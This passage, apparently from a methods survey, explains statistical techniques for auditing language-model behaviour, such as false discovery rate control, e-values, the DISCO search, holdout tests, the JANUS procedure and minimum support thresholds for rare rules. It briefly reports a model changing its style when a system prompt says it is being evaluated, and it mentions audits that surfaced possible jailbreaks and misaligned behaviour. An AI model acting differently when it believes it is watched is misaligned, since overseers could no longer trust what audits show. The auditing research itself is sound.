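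Their solution is to estimate the limit on separate data. They look for premises X whose confidence for some fixed outcome exceeds a level a, using the binomial test for a minimum confidence. The smallest p-value a premise can reach is a raised to the power of its support. They set aside 20% of the data, run the procedure there, and note the number of candidates $\hat{K}$ and the number reported $\hat{k}$. A premise is *quasi-testable* if

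$$a^{s(X)} \le \frac{\alpha}{c(\hat{K})} \cdot \frac{\hat{k}}{\hat{K}}$$

where c is 1 for Benjamini-Hochberg. This gives a minimum support, and the real test then uses the other 80% of the data. The outcomes in that 80% have no influence on which premises are tested, so the p-values remain valid.

For example, if a is 0.5 and the calibration data suggest that 40 of 3,200 candidates will be reported, a premise needs at least 11 responses under Benjamini-Hochberg and at least 16 under a Bonferroni correction. Benjamini-Hochberg can therefore report rules about somewhat rarer categories.

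In synthetic data with known patterns, the family-wise version found 166 true patterns on average and almost no false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg version found 231 true and 4.1 false, for a false discovery rate of 0.017, well under the target of 0.05, but 99% of its runs contained at least one false pattern. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version found 184 true and 0.4 false. These rates look better than they should because every true pattern was a combination of the same ten items, and four false patterns are not few compared with ten.

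Getting small enough p-values from shuffled tables can take a lot of computation. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, cite guidelines that recommend about 10,000 random draws per hypothesis for 1,000 hypotheses and a target of 0.05. They reduce the number of draws by pooling evidence across similar hypotheses. One of their two decision rules keeps its guarantee even if the assumed similarities are wrong, and the other makes more discoveries but may slightly exceed the target.

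### Testing in sequence against what is already known

To avoid redundant findings, Dalleiger and Vreeken's algorithm, SPASS, tests each pattern against a model of the data that already includes every pattern found so far. In the illustrative table, the link between D and W would not count as a separate finding once the model included the links between M and W and between M and D.

The candidates now depend on earlier discoveries, so SPASS can't sort all the p-values at the end. Instead it uses *alpha-investing*, which treats the tolerated error as a budget. At α = 0.05 the budget starts at 0.025. Every test uses some of it, and every discovery adds 0.025. Without a discovery, the threshold would fall quickly, to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ by the hundredth test. The order of testing therefore matters a lot, so at each step SPASS tests the candidate that looks most significant.

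That choice weakens the guarantee. The proof assumes that each p-value is valid when the procedure reaches it, but SPASS picks the smallest p-value from a pool of candidates computed on the same data. Among 100 independent p-values from false patterns, the smallest is below 0.01 with probability 63%. SPASS nevertheless reported nothing in pure noise, so the experiments support its error control better than the proof does.

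SPASS came close to the true number of patterns in the synthetic data. With 20,000 items, the version with rate control needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much data as the family-wise version. On one set of lung cancer data, the family-wise version reported three patterns and the version with rate control reported 1,353, though nobody knows how many of those 1,353 are real.

### Knockoff copies of autoencoder features

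*Knockoffs* estimate the number of false discoveries without using p-values at all. For each feature, the analyst generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no additional information about the outcome. A single predictor then receives the originals and the copies together. Let $w_j$ be the weight the predictor gives feature j minus the weight it gives the copy, ignoring signs in both cases. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method reports every feature with $w_j \ge t$, for the smallest t that satisfies

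$$\frac{1 + |\{j : w_j \le -t\}|}{|\{j : w_j \ge t\}|} \le \alpha$$

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The outcome was whether a movie review was positive or negative, and the candidates were the 512 most active of 32,768 autoencoder features. At a target of 0.1, the method selected 129 features, which implies that at most 11 copies beat their originals by the margin required for selection.

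Knockoffs handle redundancy better than a list of separate tests, because a feature has to add something to what the others already provide.

The guarantee depends on how realistic the copies are. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution fitted to the activations, but autoencoder activations are never negative and usually zero, so the stated rate of 0.1 is only approximate. Some of the 383 unselected features, which the paper describes as noise, could instead be weak or partly redundant. Keeping only the most active features also discards many rare ones before the test.

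### When a language model proposes the hypotheses

Every method described so far starts from a table whose columns limit the possible rules. An auditor can instead ask a language model to suggest hypotheses in plain English, query the target model, look at the answers and suggest more. No one can then list the candidate hypotheses beforehand, and their content and number depend on earlier results.

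*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how often such searches go wrong. It tested five methods from earlier work on auditing and red-teaming, none of which used a statistical test. The simplest asks the target model to describe its own behaviour. The most elaborate is an "investigator agent" that logs all queries and answers and uses the log to choose the next queries. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which an image generator favours cats of a certain colour.

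The paper puts their false discovery rates at about 0.4 to 0.95. Results for individual tasks vary more, and the investigator agent averaged 0.27 on text tasks. Self-description did worst on text, at 0.93. One image model's self-description included often failing to complete symmetrical patterns that were dense or had dark backgrounds, but when the researchers tested this, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100.

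### E-values and the eBH procedure

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that allows testing to continue. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the money held by a bettor who started with $1 and bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.

One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

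$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

for some κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. If the auditor collects a new batch of responses for the same hypothesis, the two e-values can simply be multiplied, so two batches with p = 0.01 give 25. Multiplying p-values would not be valid. For a true null hypothesis, the product of two independent p-values falls below 0.05 about 20% of the time.

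The *eBH procedure* is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. With K hypotheses, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value satisfies

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. Suppose five hypotheses have e-values of 60, 30, 18, 4 and 0.5, and α is 0.1. The limits are 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and 10, so eBH reports three.

If eBH reports k hypotheses, each has an e-value e of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αe/K. Each false hypothesis on the list adds 1/k to the false share, so the share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. These e-values each average at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the average false share is at most α. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the hypotheses are related, so eBH needs no correction for dependence.

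This flexibility reduces statistical power. None of the five illustrative p-values from the Benjamini-Hochberg example would pass eBH after conversion to e-values with κ = 0.5, even at α = 0.1. E-values make more sense when the auditor can keep collecting evidence.

Madras and colleagues first used eBH as a wrapper. The language model uses half the queries to find hypotheses, and the other half are used to test them on new outputs. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the target of 0.1, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same number of queries.

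### How DISCO works

eBH needs K, the number of hypotheses, in advance. An auditor who doesn't know how many hypotheses the search will test has to use an upper limit. If the limit were 30 in the five-hypothesis example, the largest e-value would have to reach 300 to pass on its own, and eBH would report nothing. The proof no longer holds if the auditor uses the actual number afterwards, because that number may depend on the e-values.

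DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) restricts the search so that it can use the actual number. Each round goes as follows:

1. A language model chooses a hypothesis, either a new one or one that is still open.
2. For a new hypothesis, the system fixes the statistical test and the baseline rate before generating any queries. A separate call to the language model then writes a batch of 20 to 50 prompts.
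3. The target model answers, a judge labels the answers, and the test gives a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running total, which starts at 1.
5. If the total reaches a ceiling (50 in the main experiments), or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of rounds (three), the system freezes it. It also abandons hypotheses whose total falls below 0.99.

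When the queries run out, DISCO applies eBH with K equal to the number of hypotheses it tested.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. The hypotheses must not change. The model that chooses them may be given only the broad range each total falls in, not the total itself or the responses. The p-values of a false hypothesis must follow a known distribution, which the researchers ensure by adding a small random adjustment. Finally, the target's answer to a prompt must not depend on earlier prompts, so a target that has memory of past conversations would violate this assumption.

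Hiding the exact totals means that, within a given range, a false hypothesis's total can't influence how many others the search tries. What remains is the risk that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling. The false discovery rate is at most

$$\alpha A + K_{\max} H$$

where A is the average final total of a false hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, H is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches it, and K_max is the most hypotheses the budget allows. Simulation gives A and H. With κ = 0.2, a ceiling of 50 and three rounds, A is 0.75 and H is 0.0026. For α = 0.05 and at most 30 hypotheses, the bound is 0.0375 + 0.078, or about 0.12, more than twice the target. With κ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 200, it falls to 0.052.

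The main experiments used a bound calculated after each run. It holds provided no false hypothesis reached the ceiling, a condition that was at least 97% likely to be met on average. If we assume that every rule reported in the other 3% of cases is false, the overall guarantee is about 0.13 for a target of 0.1. The experiments also included a version in which the chooser sees the exact totals and the responses. This version relies on a different bound, which becomes useless if an unfrozen total gets large.

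### How DISCO compared

The table gives averages per run for a target of 0.1. The fixed-limit search is similar to DISCO but sets K to the upper limit. The simple cutoff reports a hypothesis once its total passes 10 and doesn't guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate.

| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.0 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
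| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Fixed-limit search | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| Simple cutoff | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO found over 60% more true behaviours than the fixed-limit search, and more than even the investigator agent without error control. But the simple cutoff did about as well, so the guarantee added little on these tasks. It mattered in a synthetic test where real behaviours were rare, because the simple cutoff exceeded its error target there while DISCO stayed within it. An auditor looking for something unusual is probably in a situation closer to the synthetic test. DISCO did worse than the plain investigator agent on one image task, completing symmetrical patterns, where it averaged one true discovery compared with the agent's two or so.

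No list of the models' true behaviours exists, so the researchers tested each reported behaviour again with 100 new queries and counted it as a true discovery if the p-value was at most 0.05. They mainly used the *Storey estimator* for the false discovery rate. About half the p-values of false hypotheses should exceed 0.5, so the estimator doubles the number above 0.5 and divides by the number reported. If 3 of 20 reported behaviours had p-values above 0.5, the estimate would be 6/20, or 0.30. The two methods sometimes disagree on a single task but give similar results on average.

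Replication can miss a real but small effect, since 100 queries may not be enough. It can also confirm a mistake, because the same language model ran both the search and the verification, including the prompts and the judges. A judge that mislabels an attribute in one phase may do the same in the other. Madras and colleagues warn that a behaviour may not generalize beyond the way their system generates prompts. They also suspect that some hypotheses were too poorly specified to verify, which may explain why a few of the methods wrapped in eBH exceeded the target.

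Redundancy is still a problem. DISCO instructs the language model to avoid trivial variations on earlier hypotheses, but two rewordings of the same hypothesis still count as two discoveries under the guarantee. The researchers also leave open how to handle reused data or hypotheses that change during the search. For now, an auditor who sharpens the wording of a hypothesis partway through has to treat it as a new one, restarting its total at 1 and testing it on new queries.

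## Confirming selected rules on new outputs

DISCO requires an auditor who rewords a hypothesis to restart its test on new queries, so the auditor forms the hypothesis from earlier responses and tests it on later ones. The *holdout method* does the same with a table that already exists. The analyst sets aside some responses, called the holdout, searches the rest in any way, and then tests the selected rules on the holdout. Because the holdout did not influence the selection, the correction has to count only the selected rules, not every candidate. Webb (2007) points out in *Discovering Significant Patterns* that this works with any search program and any significance test. It limits the family-wise error rate as long as the rows are independent.

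Suppose the illustrative table has 20 columns and the analyst splits the 1,000 responses into two halves of 500. The search selects 30 rules from the first half, including D ⇒ W. To pass on the holdout, a rule must have a p-value of at most 0.05/30, or 0.0017, whereas a correction for all 10,485,740 candidates would require 4.8 × 10⁻⁹. If the split divides every group evenly, 8 of the 10 holdout responses that name a dose refer the user to a professional. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁵, so D ⇒ W passes, although it narrowly failed the full correction on all 1,000 responses. The rule would also pass with seven referrals out of 10, but not with six. It would pass in roughly 85% of random splits.

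### Gains and costs of splitting the table

Halving a table roughly replaces a small p-value with its square root. On the whole table, a rule must have p ≤ α/K, where K is the number of candidates. On the holdout, it must have √p ≤ α/k, where k is the number of rules selected. The holdout is therefore the easier test only if

$$K > \frac{k^2}{\alpha}$$

At α = 0.05, the split is worthwhile only if the search covers more than 18,000 candidates for 30 selected rules, or more than five million for 500.

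The gain is small for rare categories. A rule that concludes W and has no exceptions needs five holdout responses with the premise to pass at 0.0017. That requires about ten such responses in the whole table, compared with 12 under the full correction.

The search half can also miss a true rule. Liu and colleagues planted a rule covering 400 rows and searched half the table with a minimum support of 200. A random split often left fewer than 200 of those rows in the search half, so the rule never reached the holdout. In Webb's synthetic data, too, most of the unreported true rules had not been selected for the holdout test, and few had failed it. Testing more candidates on the holdout usually led to more true discoveries, even though each candidate then faced a stricter threshold. Applying an ordinary significance test during the search also helped, because it kept strong but redundant rules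 from crowding the candidate list.

These two studies reach opposite conclusions about using a holdout. In Webb's experiments on ten real datasets, a holdout found the most rules on seven and a Bonferroni correction found the most on three. Liu and colleagues advise against a holdout because it found their planted rule least often. The number of candidates probably explains much of the disagreement. Webb's search spaces, with premises of up to four conditions, ranged from about 600,000 to 5 × 10¹⁹ rules. Liu and colleagues tested only 13,064 rules on their loan data, and sent every rule with a p-value of at most 0.05 to the holdout. Even if all the rules had been false, about 650 would have gone through. For a search of that size, a holdout breaks even at about 25. Webb also notes that the minimum support in the experiments favoured the holdout somewhat.

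Both approaches prevent false reports. Webb ran a rule miner on 100 tables of random data, each with 10,000 rows and 100 columns. Without any correction for the search, the miner returned its limit of 1,000 rules from every table, all of them false. With either a Bonferroni correction or a holdout, it returned none.

### How a holdout gets spoiled

A holdout gives a valid test only once. An analyst might see the results, adjust a column definition, search again and test the new rules on the same holdout. Ten such rounds, each with a 5% risk of a false report, would carry about a 40% risk of at least one false report if they were independent. The real risk may be higher because the holdout has now influenced the choice of rules, and only new data restore the guarantee. For the same reason, the analyst has to fix every column definition, including the activation thresholds of autoencoder features,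 without looking at the holdout's results.

Splitting the responses to one prompt across both halves is a less obvious mistake. In the extreme case, each prompt has two responses with identical attributes, and one goes into each half. The holdout is then a copy of the search half, so every coincidental pattern in the search half reappears there and seems confirmed. The analyst should split by prompt, or by case if several prompts describe the same case.

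Even a careful split can't reveal errors that one judge repeats in both halves, so the analyst should also read some of the holdout responses.

An analysis with several stages of selection may need its data split into more than two parts. Liu and Kashima split their shopping data three ways. Their program mines rules from 70% of the purchases and tests them on another 10%, using Fisher's test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A language model then rates how surprising the remaining rules are, and the program picks ten that are surprising and differ from one another. The chosen rules get a final check on the last 20%, which is unused until then. Liu and Kashima added the test on the middle 10% because many of the chosen rules had failed the final check in early experiments, especially in small datasets.

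All the rules passed in the dataset of 3.3 million orders, but only 74% and 84% did in two datasets with fewer than 10,000 purchases each. Selecting the most surprising rules may favour the false ones that got through the middle stage. The final holdouts were also small, so some true rules probably failed. Rules that a language model proposed directly, after reading a sample of purchases and being told to look for surprises, scored far higher for surprise, but only 44%, 10% and 2% of them passed in the three datasets.

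### Selected rules look stronger than they are

Suppose 100 rules all have a true confidence of 0.5, and each premise covers 20 responses in the search half. The best of them will have an observed confidence of about 0.77 on average, simply because it is the best of 100. On new responses its confidence will average 0.5 again. Reports should therefore give a rule's confidence in the holdout, not in the data that selected it. (If the holdout also discards weak rules, those that remain will still look slightly too strong.)

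Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much more often a language model answered incorrectly when a question had some property than when it did not. Of 34 properties of questions about long documents, 20 had a gap of at least 10 percentage points in the search half, but only one stood out against shuffled data. Its gap shrank from 36 points in the search half to 5 on the holdout.

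### JANUS

Repantis and colleagues' procedure, JANUS, combines a holdout with artificial attributes called *decoys*. It starts from a fixed list of L attributes of the questions and works as follows:

1. Divide the questions into a search half and a holdout.
2. Create K decoys. Each is a randomly chosen attribute whose yes/no labels have been shuffled among the questions in the search half, so it covers as many questions as before but has no real link to the errors.
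3. For a threshold τ, count the real attributes, R(τ), and the decoys, D(τ), with an error gap of at least τ in either direction. Estimate the share of false attributes among those selected as

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,\,R(\tau))}$$

4. Use the smallest τ for which this estimate is at most 0.10, and select every attribute that reaches it.
5. Report a selected attribute only if its gap on the holdout has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough questions on each side.

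For example, if six of the 10 attributes and 12 of the 200 decoys reach a threshold, the estimate is (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10, which is just low enough.

The main test used 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a document made of linked tables. Repantis and colleagues varied five properties, including the number of lookups needed and the position of the relevant rows, and added five combinations of them. The model got 58 wrong. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved long chains of lookups. The error rate was 65% when getting from the project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. Several of the wrong answers were codes from partway along the chain. The sixth pattern was that the model made fewer errors when the relevant rows came late in their tables (22.5% against 50%). The six patterns therefore amount to about two findings, one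 of which the researchers had built into the questions.

JANUS confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks: 150 MuSiQue questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and 115 LongBench v2 questions about long documents. Standard tests gave about the same results as the decoys. Using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a limit of 0.10, they selected the same six patterns in the main test and none on the benchmarks.

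To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern JANUS found was false. With the settings of the original audits, it reported at least one pattern in 3.3% of the shuffled versions of the main test, 2.6% for MuSiQue and 8.5% for LongBench v2. The corresponding figures for Benjamini-Hochberg with the same holdout rule were between 1.4% and 1.6%. The number of decoys made a big difference on LongBench v2, which had 41 attributes:

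| Decoys | Any false pattern selected | Any false pattern confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 3.7% |

With 100 decoys, an attribute that beats them all gets an estimated false share of zero, regardless of the size of its gap. If there were no real patterns and the gaps were independent, the largest of the 141 gaps would belong to a real attribute 41/141, or 29%, of the time. The observed rate of 22.6% is lower, probably because many attributes overlap. Decoys are easy to make, so there is little reason to use only 100.

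JANUS also misses most moderate effects at these sample sizes. In simulations where one attribute raised the error rate from 40% to 55%, it confirmed the attribute in 8.7% of runs with the main test's settings, 9.7% with MuSiQue's and 3.8% with LongBench v2's. For it to confirm the attribute in 80% of runs, the difference had to be about 36 or 37 points with the first two settings and 46 or 47 with LongBench v2's. An audit like the LongBench v2 one is therefore more likely to report something false when there is nothing to find than to confirm a real 15-point difference. That audit found no patterns, but this is very weak evidence that the benchmark has none.

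Repantis and colleagues give a formula for planning a larger holdout. If the error rate is p₀ without the attribute and p₀ + δ with it, a share π of the questions have the attribute, and the minimum gap is c, then passing the holdout with 80% probability takes about

$$n = \frac{0.84^2}{(\delta - c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

questions. For a rise from 40% to 55% and a minimum gap of 10 points, this is about 280 if half the questions have the attribute and about 3,600 if only 2% do. A true gap of exactly 10 points passes only about half the time, however large the holdout is.

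### Drawing new outputs to order

An auditor can usually get more responses from a model, whereas a shop can't rerun last year's purchases. The auditor can therefore search all 1,000 illustrative responses, instead of holding some back for testing, and then generate a test set as large as the selected rules need.

An analyst can also choose new prompts that make a rare premise appear more often in the responses. Fifty-nine responses that name a dose could put the lower bound for D ⇒ M above 0.95, but collecting them with prompts like the original ones would take about 2,950 responses. If half of all questions about medicines led to a response that names a dose, about 118 such questions would be enough, though the result would then apply only to questions about medicines.

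Sampling new responses to the old prompts takes less effort than using new prompts, but it is a weaker test. It shows whether the rule depended on the particular responses the model happened to give, but not whether it depended on the choice of prompts, so a general claim about the model requires testing on new prompts.

With enough new responses, even trivial rules pass. If a premise raised the rate of W from 20.6% to 21.1%, a million responses, half with the premise and half without, would put the difference about six standard errors from zero. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) proves a related result for pairs of features that jointly affect a model's predictions. Its method trains two models on separate data and checks how much of a pattern in the first reappears in the second. A criterion based on this proportion alone can keep arbitrarily weak patterns, because the training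 method may produce the same faint pattern in both models. The paper therefore also requires a minimum strength. JANUS's 10-point minimum has the same purpose, and an analyst should choose such a minimum before generating the test set.

An auditor can also change the prompts to test whether X causes Y. Suppose responses to clinicians recommend seeing a professional less often, but clinicians also ask about different problems. The auditor can write each question in two versions that differ only in who is asking. Say 30 of 100 pairs get a recommendation only in the patient's version and 10 only in the clinician's. If the asker made no difference, the chance of a split at least that uneven in that direction would be 0.001. This calculation leaves out the other 60 pairs, where both versions get the same result. The mental health audit by Flathers and colleagues had a similar design.

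A rule is harder to confirm on new outputs when its premise is a property of the response. An analyst can instruct the model to name a dose, but the instruction itself may affect whether the model refers the user to a professional.

### From a pair of features to a tested trigger

Jiang and colleagues carried out the whole sequence, from an automatic search to tests on new prompts. Their toolkit passes each text through Llama 3.3 70B and records which of 65,536 autoencoder features are active. The texts can come from any model or dataset, because Llama is used only to process them. The toolkit then calculates NPMI for pairs of features and keeps those with a high value, except for obvious pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet".

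Researchers tested the toolkit by planting 10 unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones. The 10 texts were in Croatian and full of emojis in one version, explained baseball rules in slang in another, and gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone in a third. The toolkit recovered the planted links every time. A language model that read the same texts and looked for correlations found the links inconsistently, and its answers changed when the texts were reordered.

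Ten texts are enough to rule out chance here, but a much smaller number would not be, because there are about 2.1 billion pairs of features. If every feature appeared in three randomly chosen texts out of 1,000, about 13 pairs would match perfectly, and the toolkit has no significance test to remove them.

For real texts, Jiang and colleagues used a language model as a judge to verify pairs. They wrote a new description of each feature, had the judge decide which texts matched it, and recalculated NPMI from the judge's labels. Pairs from the toolkit generally scored higher than pairs that a language model had proposed. The judge worked on a sample of the same texts, so this check catches features with misleading descriptions but not coincidences in the data. A missing pair is also weak evidence that no link exists, since feature absorption can hide one.

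The most complete case concerns Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In 10,000 of its training examples, the toolkit linked features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt to a feature for "hope" in the response. Reading the examples showed that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the examples.

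So far the rule described only the training data. To find out whether Tulu-3 had learned it, the researchers identified five features of the prompt that might trigger the phrase, wrote new prompts that varied them, and collected new responses. Tulu-3 used the phrase most reliably when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Even some coding questions with both features triggered it, while questions with one part and no character triggered it less often. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it. Counting pairs in the training data could not have shown which features mattered, because the features tended to occur together there.

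### Other prompts, settings and versions

The coding questions also show that a rule can be too narrow. An analyst who had confirmed "mathematics problem ⇒ hopes it is correct" on thousands of new mathematics problems would have had no reason to expect the phrase anywhere else, because confirmation covers only the kind of prompt in the test set.

A test on new outputs also covers only the settings used to generate them. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems, with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. With that prompt, structured reasoning was 19 percentage points more common and formal definitions in an academic tone were 18 points more common. A rule about either behaviour could pass every test in an audit and have a quite different confidence in ordinary use, so the test set should use the same system prompt that users will have.

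A rule can also change between versions of a model. The toolkit's comparison of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, suggested that newer models were more likely to personify objects when asked to play a character. Jiang and colleagues generated 185 new role-play prompts to test this. The share of responses with personification rose over the generations, and GPT-5 used it in almost every response, so the rule's confidence measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been far too low for GPT-5.

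Rechecking a rule on a new version of the model takes much less work than finding it. The analyst selected the rules without using the new model's responses, and so can rerun the old test prompts and correct only for the number of selected rules.

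## Choosing the minimum support when rare categories matter

A rule about a rare category can be tested for significance or on a holdout only if the search doesn't discard it first. Lowering the minimum support from 5% to 1% would keep the rules about doses in the illustrative table, but in a table with hundreds of columns, such a low threshold also lets in a huge number of combinations of common attributes. Liu, Hsu and Ma, in *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports*, call this the *rare item problem*. In their supermarket example, finding "food processor ⇒ cooking pan" requires a minimum support of about 0.5%, but the search then also returns "bread, cheese and milk ⇒ beer", which is useless because people buy all four products so often.

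Part of the difficulty is that analysts use one number for several unrelated purposes.

### What a minimum support is for

Minimum support was originally used mainly to save computing time. Only 20 of the illustrative responses have D, so no larger set that contains D can reach a minimum of 50, and the program can skip those sets. With that minimum, it counts seven sets instead of 15: the four single attributes and the three pairs of M, W and R. It stops there because only one pair reaches 50. The time saved depends on the computer and the table, and is unrelated to which rules matter. A table of 1,000 responses and 20 columns doesn't need a threshold to save time.

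A minimum support can also exclude rules with too few cases to justify any claim. The number of cases needed depends on the claim. For a claim about confidence, the relevant count is s(X), the number of cases that meet the rule's condition, but the usual threshold applies to s(XY).

Relevance is another common reason for setting a minimum support. Hahsler's *A Model-Based Frequency Constraint for Mining Associations from Transaction Data* (2006) explains that shops care about frequent products because they bring in more sales, but that this argument fails when a few expensive products earn most of the money. It also fails for model outputs when rare ones cause most of the harm. Rare outputs can still be numerous. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume,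 a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur 2,500 times daily.

A company that analyses its users' conversations may have to hide any category small enough to identify someone. The privacy threshold should ideally be a number of people, since one person can produce hundreds of responses.

It helps to write down one minimum support for computing and another for the statistics. The analyst can search a category separately if it falls below only the computing threshold, but needs more cases if it falls below the statistical one.

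### What a single threshold removes

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real conversations. They took 700,000 conversations from one week, kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement, and used a language model to list the values in Claude's responses, such as "transparency" or "patient wellbeing". This produced 3,307 distinct values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, but three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% (about 123 conversations).

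Even a minimum support of 0.04% would remove about 2,480 of the 3,307 values, including most of the undesirable ones that the researchers mention, such as "sexual exploitation" and "amorality". These undesirable values typically appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or 31. They had led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which the researchers passed on to safety teams.

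A privacy threshold had already removed any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations, and Huang and colleagues list the loss of rare interactions as a limitation. The privacy rules also normally limited them to relating two kinds of attribute at a time, so they couldn't test a rule whose premise combined a task with one of the user's values.

Huang and colleagues linked Claude's values to tasks using adjusted Pearson residuals, with a Bonferroni-corrected cut-off of 4.33. The residual for "historical accuracy" and analysing controversial historical events was 24.55, well above the cut-off. Dividing 0.05 by 3,307, the number of values, gives the same cut-off, so the correction seems to cover all the values for one task but not the number of tasks. The study grouped tasks at several levels, one of which had 458 categories. Correcting for every pair of a value and one of these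 categories would raise the cut-off to about 5.5, which the strongest associations would still exceed.

For rare values, the residual is the bigger problem. The 458 task categories average 673 conversations each. A value found in 31 conversations should overlap with a category of that size in 0.07 conversations by chance. An overlap of two gives a residual of 7.4, far above either cut-off, but the probability of getting at least two by chance is 0.002. With hundreds of categories and thousands of rare values, such coincidences would be common. An analyst who lowers the minimum support to keep rare values therefore has to replace the residual with an exact test.

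Rare values also need more careful label checks. Reviewers agreed with the extracted values in 98.8% of 80 conversations, but a sample that small can't show whether the labels are right for a value found once in 10,000 conversations. For a value that rare, false positives could outnumber true cases even if the false-positive rate is tiny.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a rule has no exceptions and the analyst wants to show that its true confidence is above c. The exact lower bound on confidence gives the number of cases needed:

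$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\alpha/K)}{\ln c}$$

In the table, K is the number of candidate rules in a Bonferroni correction, and α = 0.05. The last column gives the number of random outputs that would contain, on average, enough cases to test a single rule whose premise is true of 0.04% of outputs.

| Claim about confidence | One rule named in advance | Ten rules named in advance | 10,485,740 candidates | Random outputs for one rule |
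|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 28 | 12,500 |
| above 0.9 | 29 | 51 | 182 | 72,500 |
| above 0.95 | 59 | 104 | 374 | 147,500 |
| above 0.99 | 299 | 528 | 1,907 | 747,500 |

A single exception raises the number of cases required for one rule from 29 to 46, or from 299 to 473. Also, 72,500 random outputs would yield 29 cases only on average. For a 95% chance of getting at least 29, the analyst would need about 96,000 outputs.

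In the Anthropic data, a value with 31 conversations could barely support a claim of "confidence above 0.9", and only for a rule that was chosen in advance and had no exceptions. A value with 123 conversations could support "confidence above 0.95", even if the rule was one of ten such rules.

Other claims need fewer cases. To show that two attributes are associated at all, the analyst can use Tarone's method to find the smallest useful premise, which often covers about a dozen responses. One checked response is enough to show that a model sometimes names a dose without referring the user to a professional, so no minimum support should apply to that kind of claim.

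Showing that a behaviour is very rare takes far more outputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers committed before the analysis to the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Ruling out a rate that high for a single behaviour takes about 100,000 random outputs without a case.

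### Giving each attribute its own threshold

Liu, Hsu and Ma let the user set a minimum support for each attribute. A rule then has to meet the lowest threshold among its attributes. When nobody wants to set thresholds by hand, they suggest a formula:

$$\text{threshold}(a) = \max\big(\beta\, s(a),\; L\big)$$

L is the lowest threshold allowed, and β, between 0 and 1, controls how closely thresholds follow frequency. With β = 0.25 and L = 10 responses, the thresholds in the illustrative table are 50 for M, 51.5 for W, 15 for R and 10 for D. D ⇒ W passes with 16 supporting responses and R ⇒ W passes with 20. A combination of M and W alone would need 50. A single threshold would have to be 16 or lower to keep D ⇒ W, and it would also apply to every combination of common attributes.

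This makes the search harder, because a set can now fail while a larger set containing it passes. Suppose the thresholds are 10% for A, 20% for B and 5% for C. If A and B occur together in 9% of responses, that pair fails, but A, B and C together might still reach 5%. The algorithm therefore sorts the attributes by threshold and builds each set by starting with the attribute that has the lowest threshold. Here it starts with C, then adds A and then B, so the threshold stays at 5% as the set grows.

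Liu, Hsu and Ma tested their method on 100,000 synthetic purchases, with β = 0.25 and L = 0.2%. It produced less than 61% as many sets as a single threshold of 0.2%. They report a much larger reduction on real data, where item frequencies varied more.

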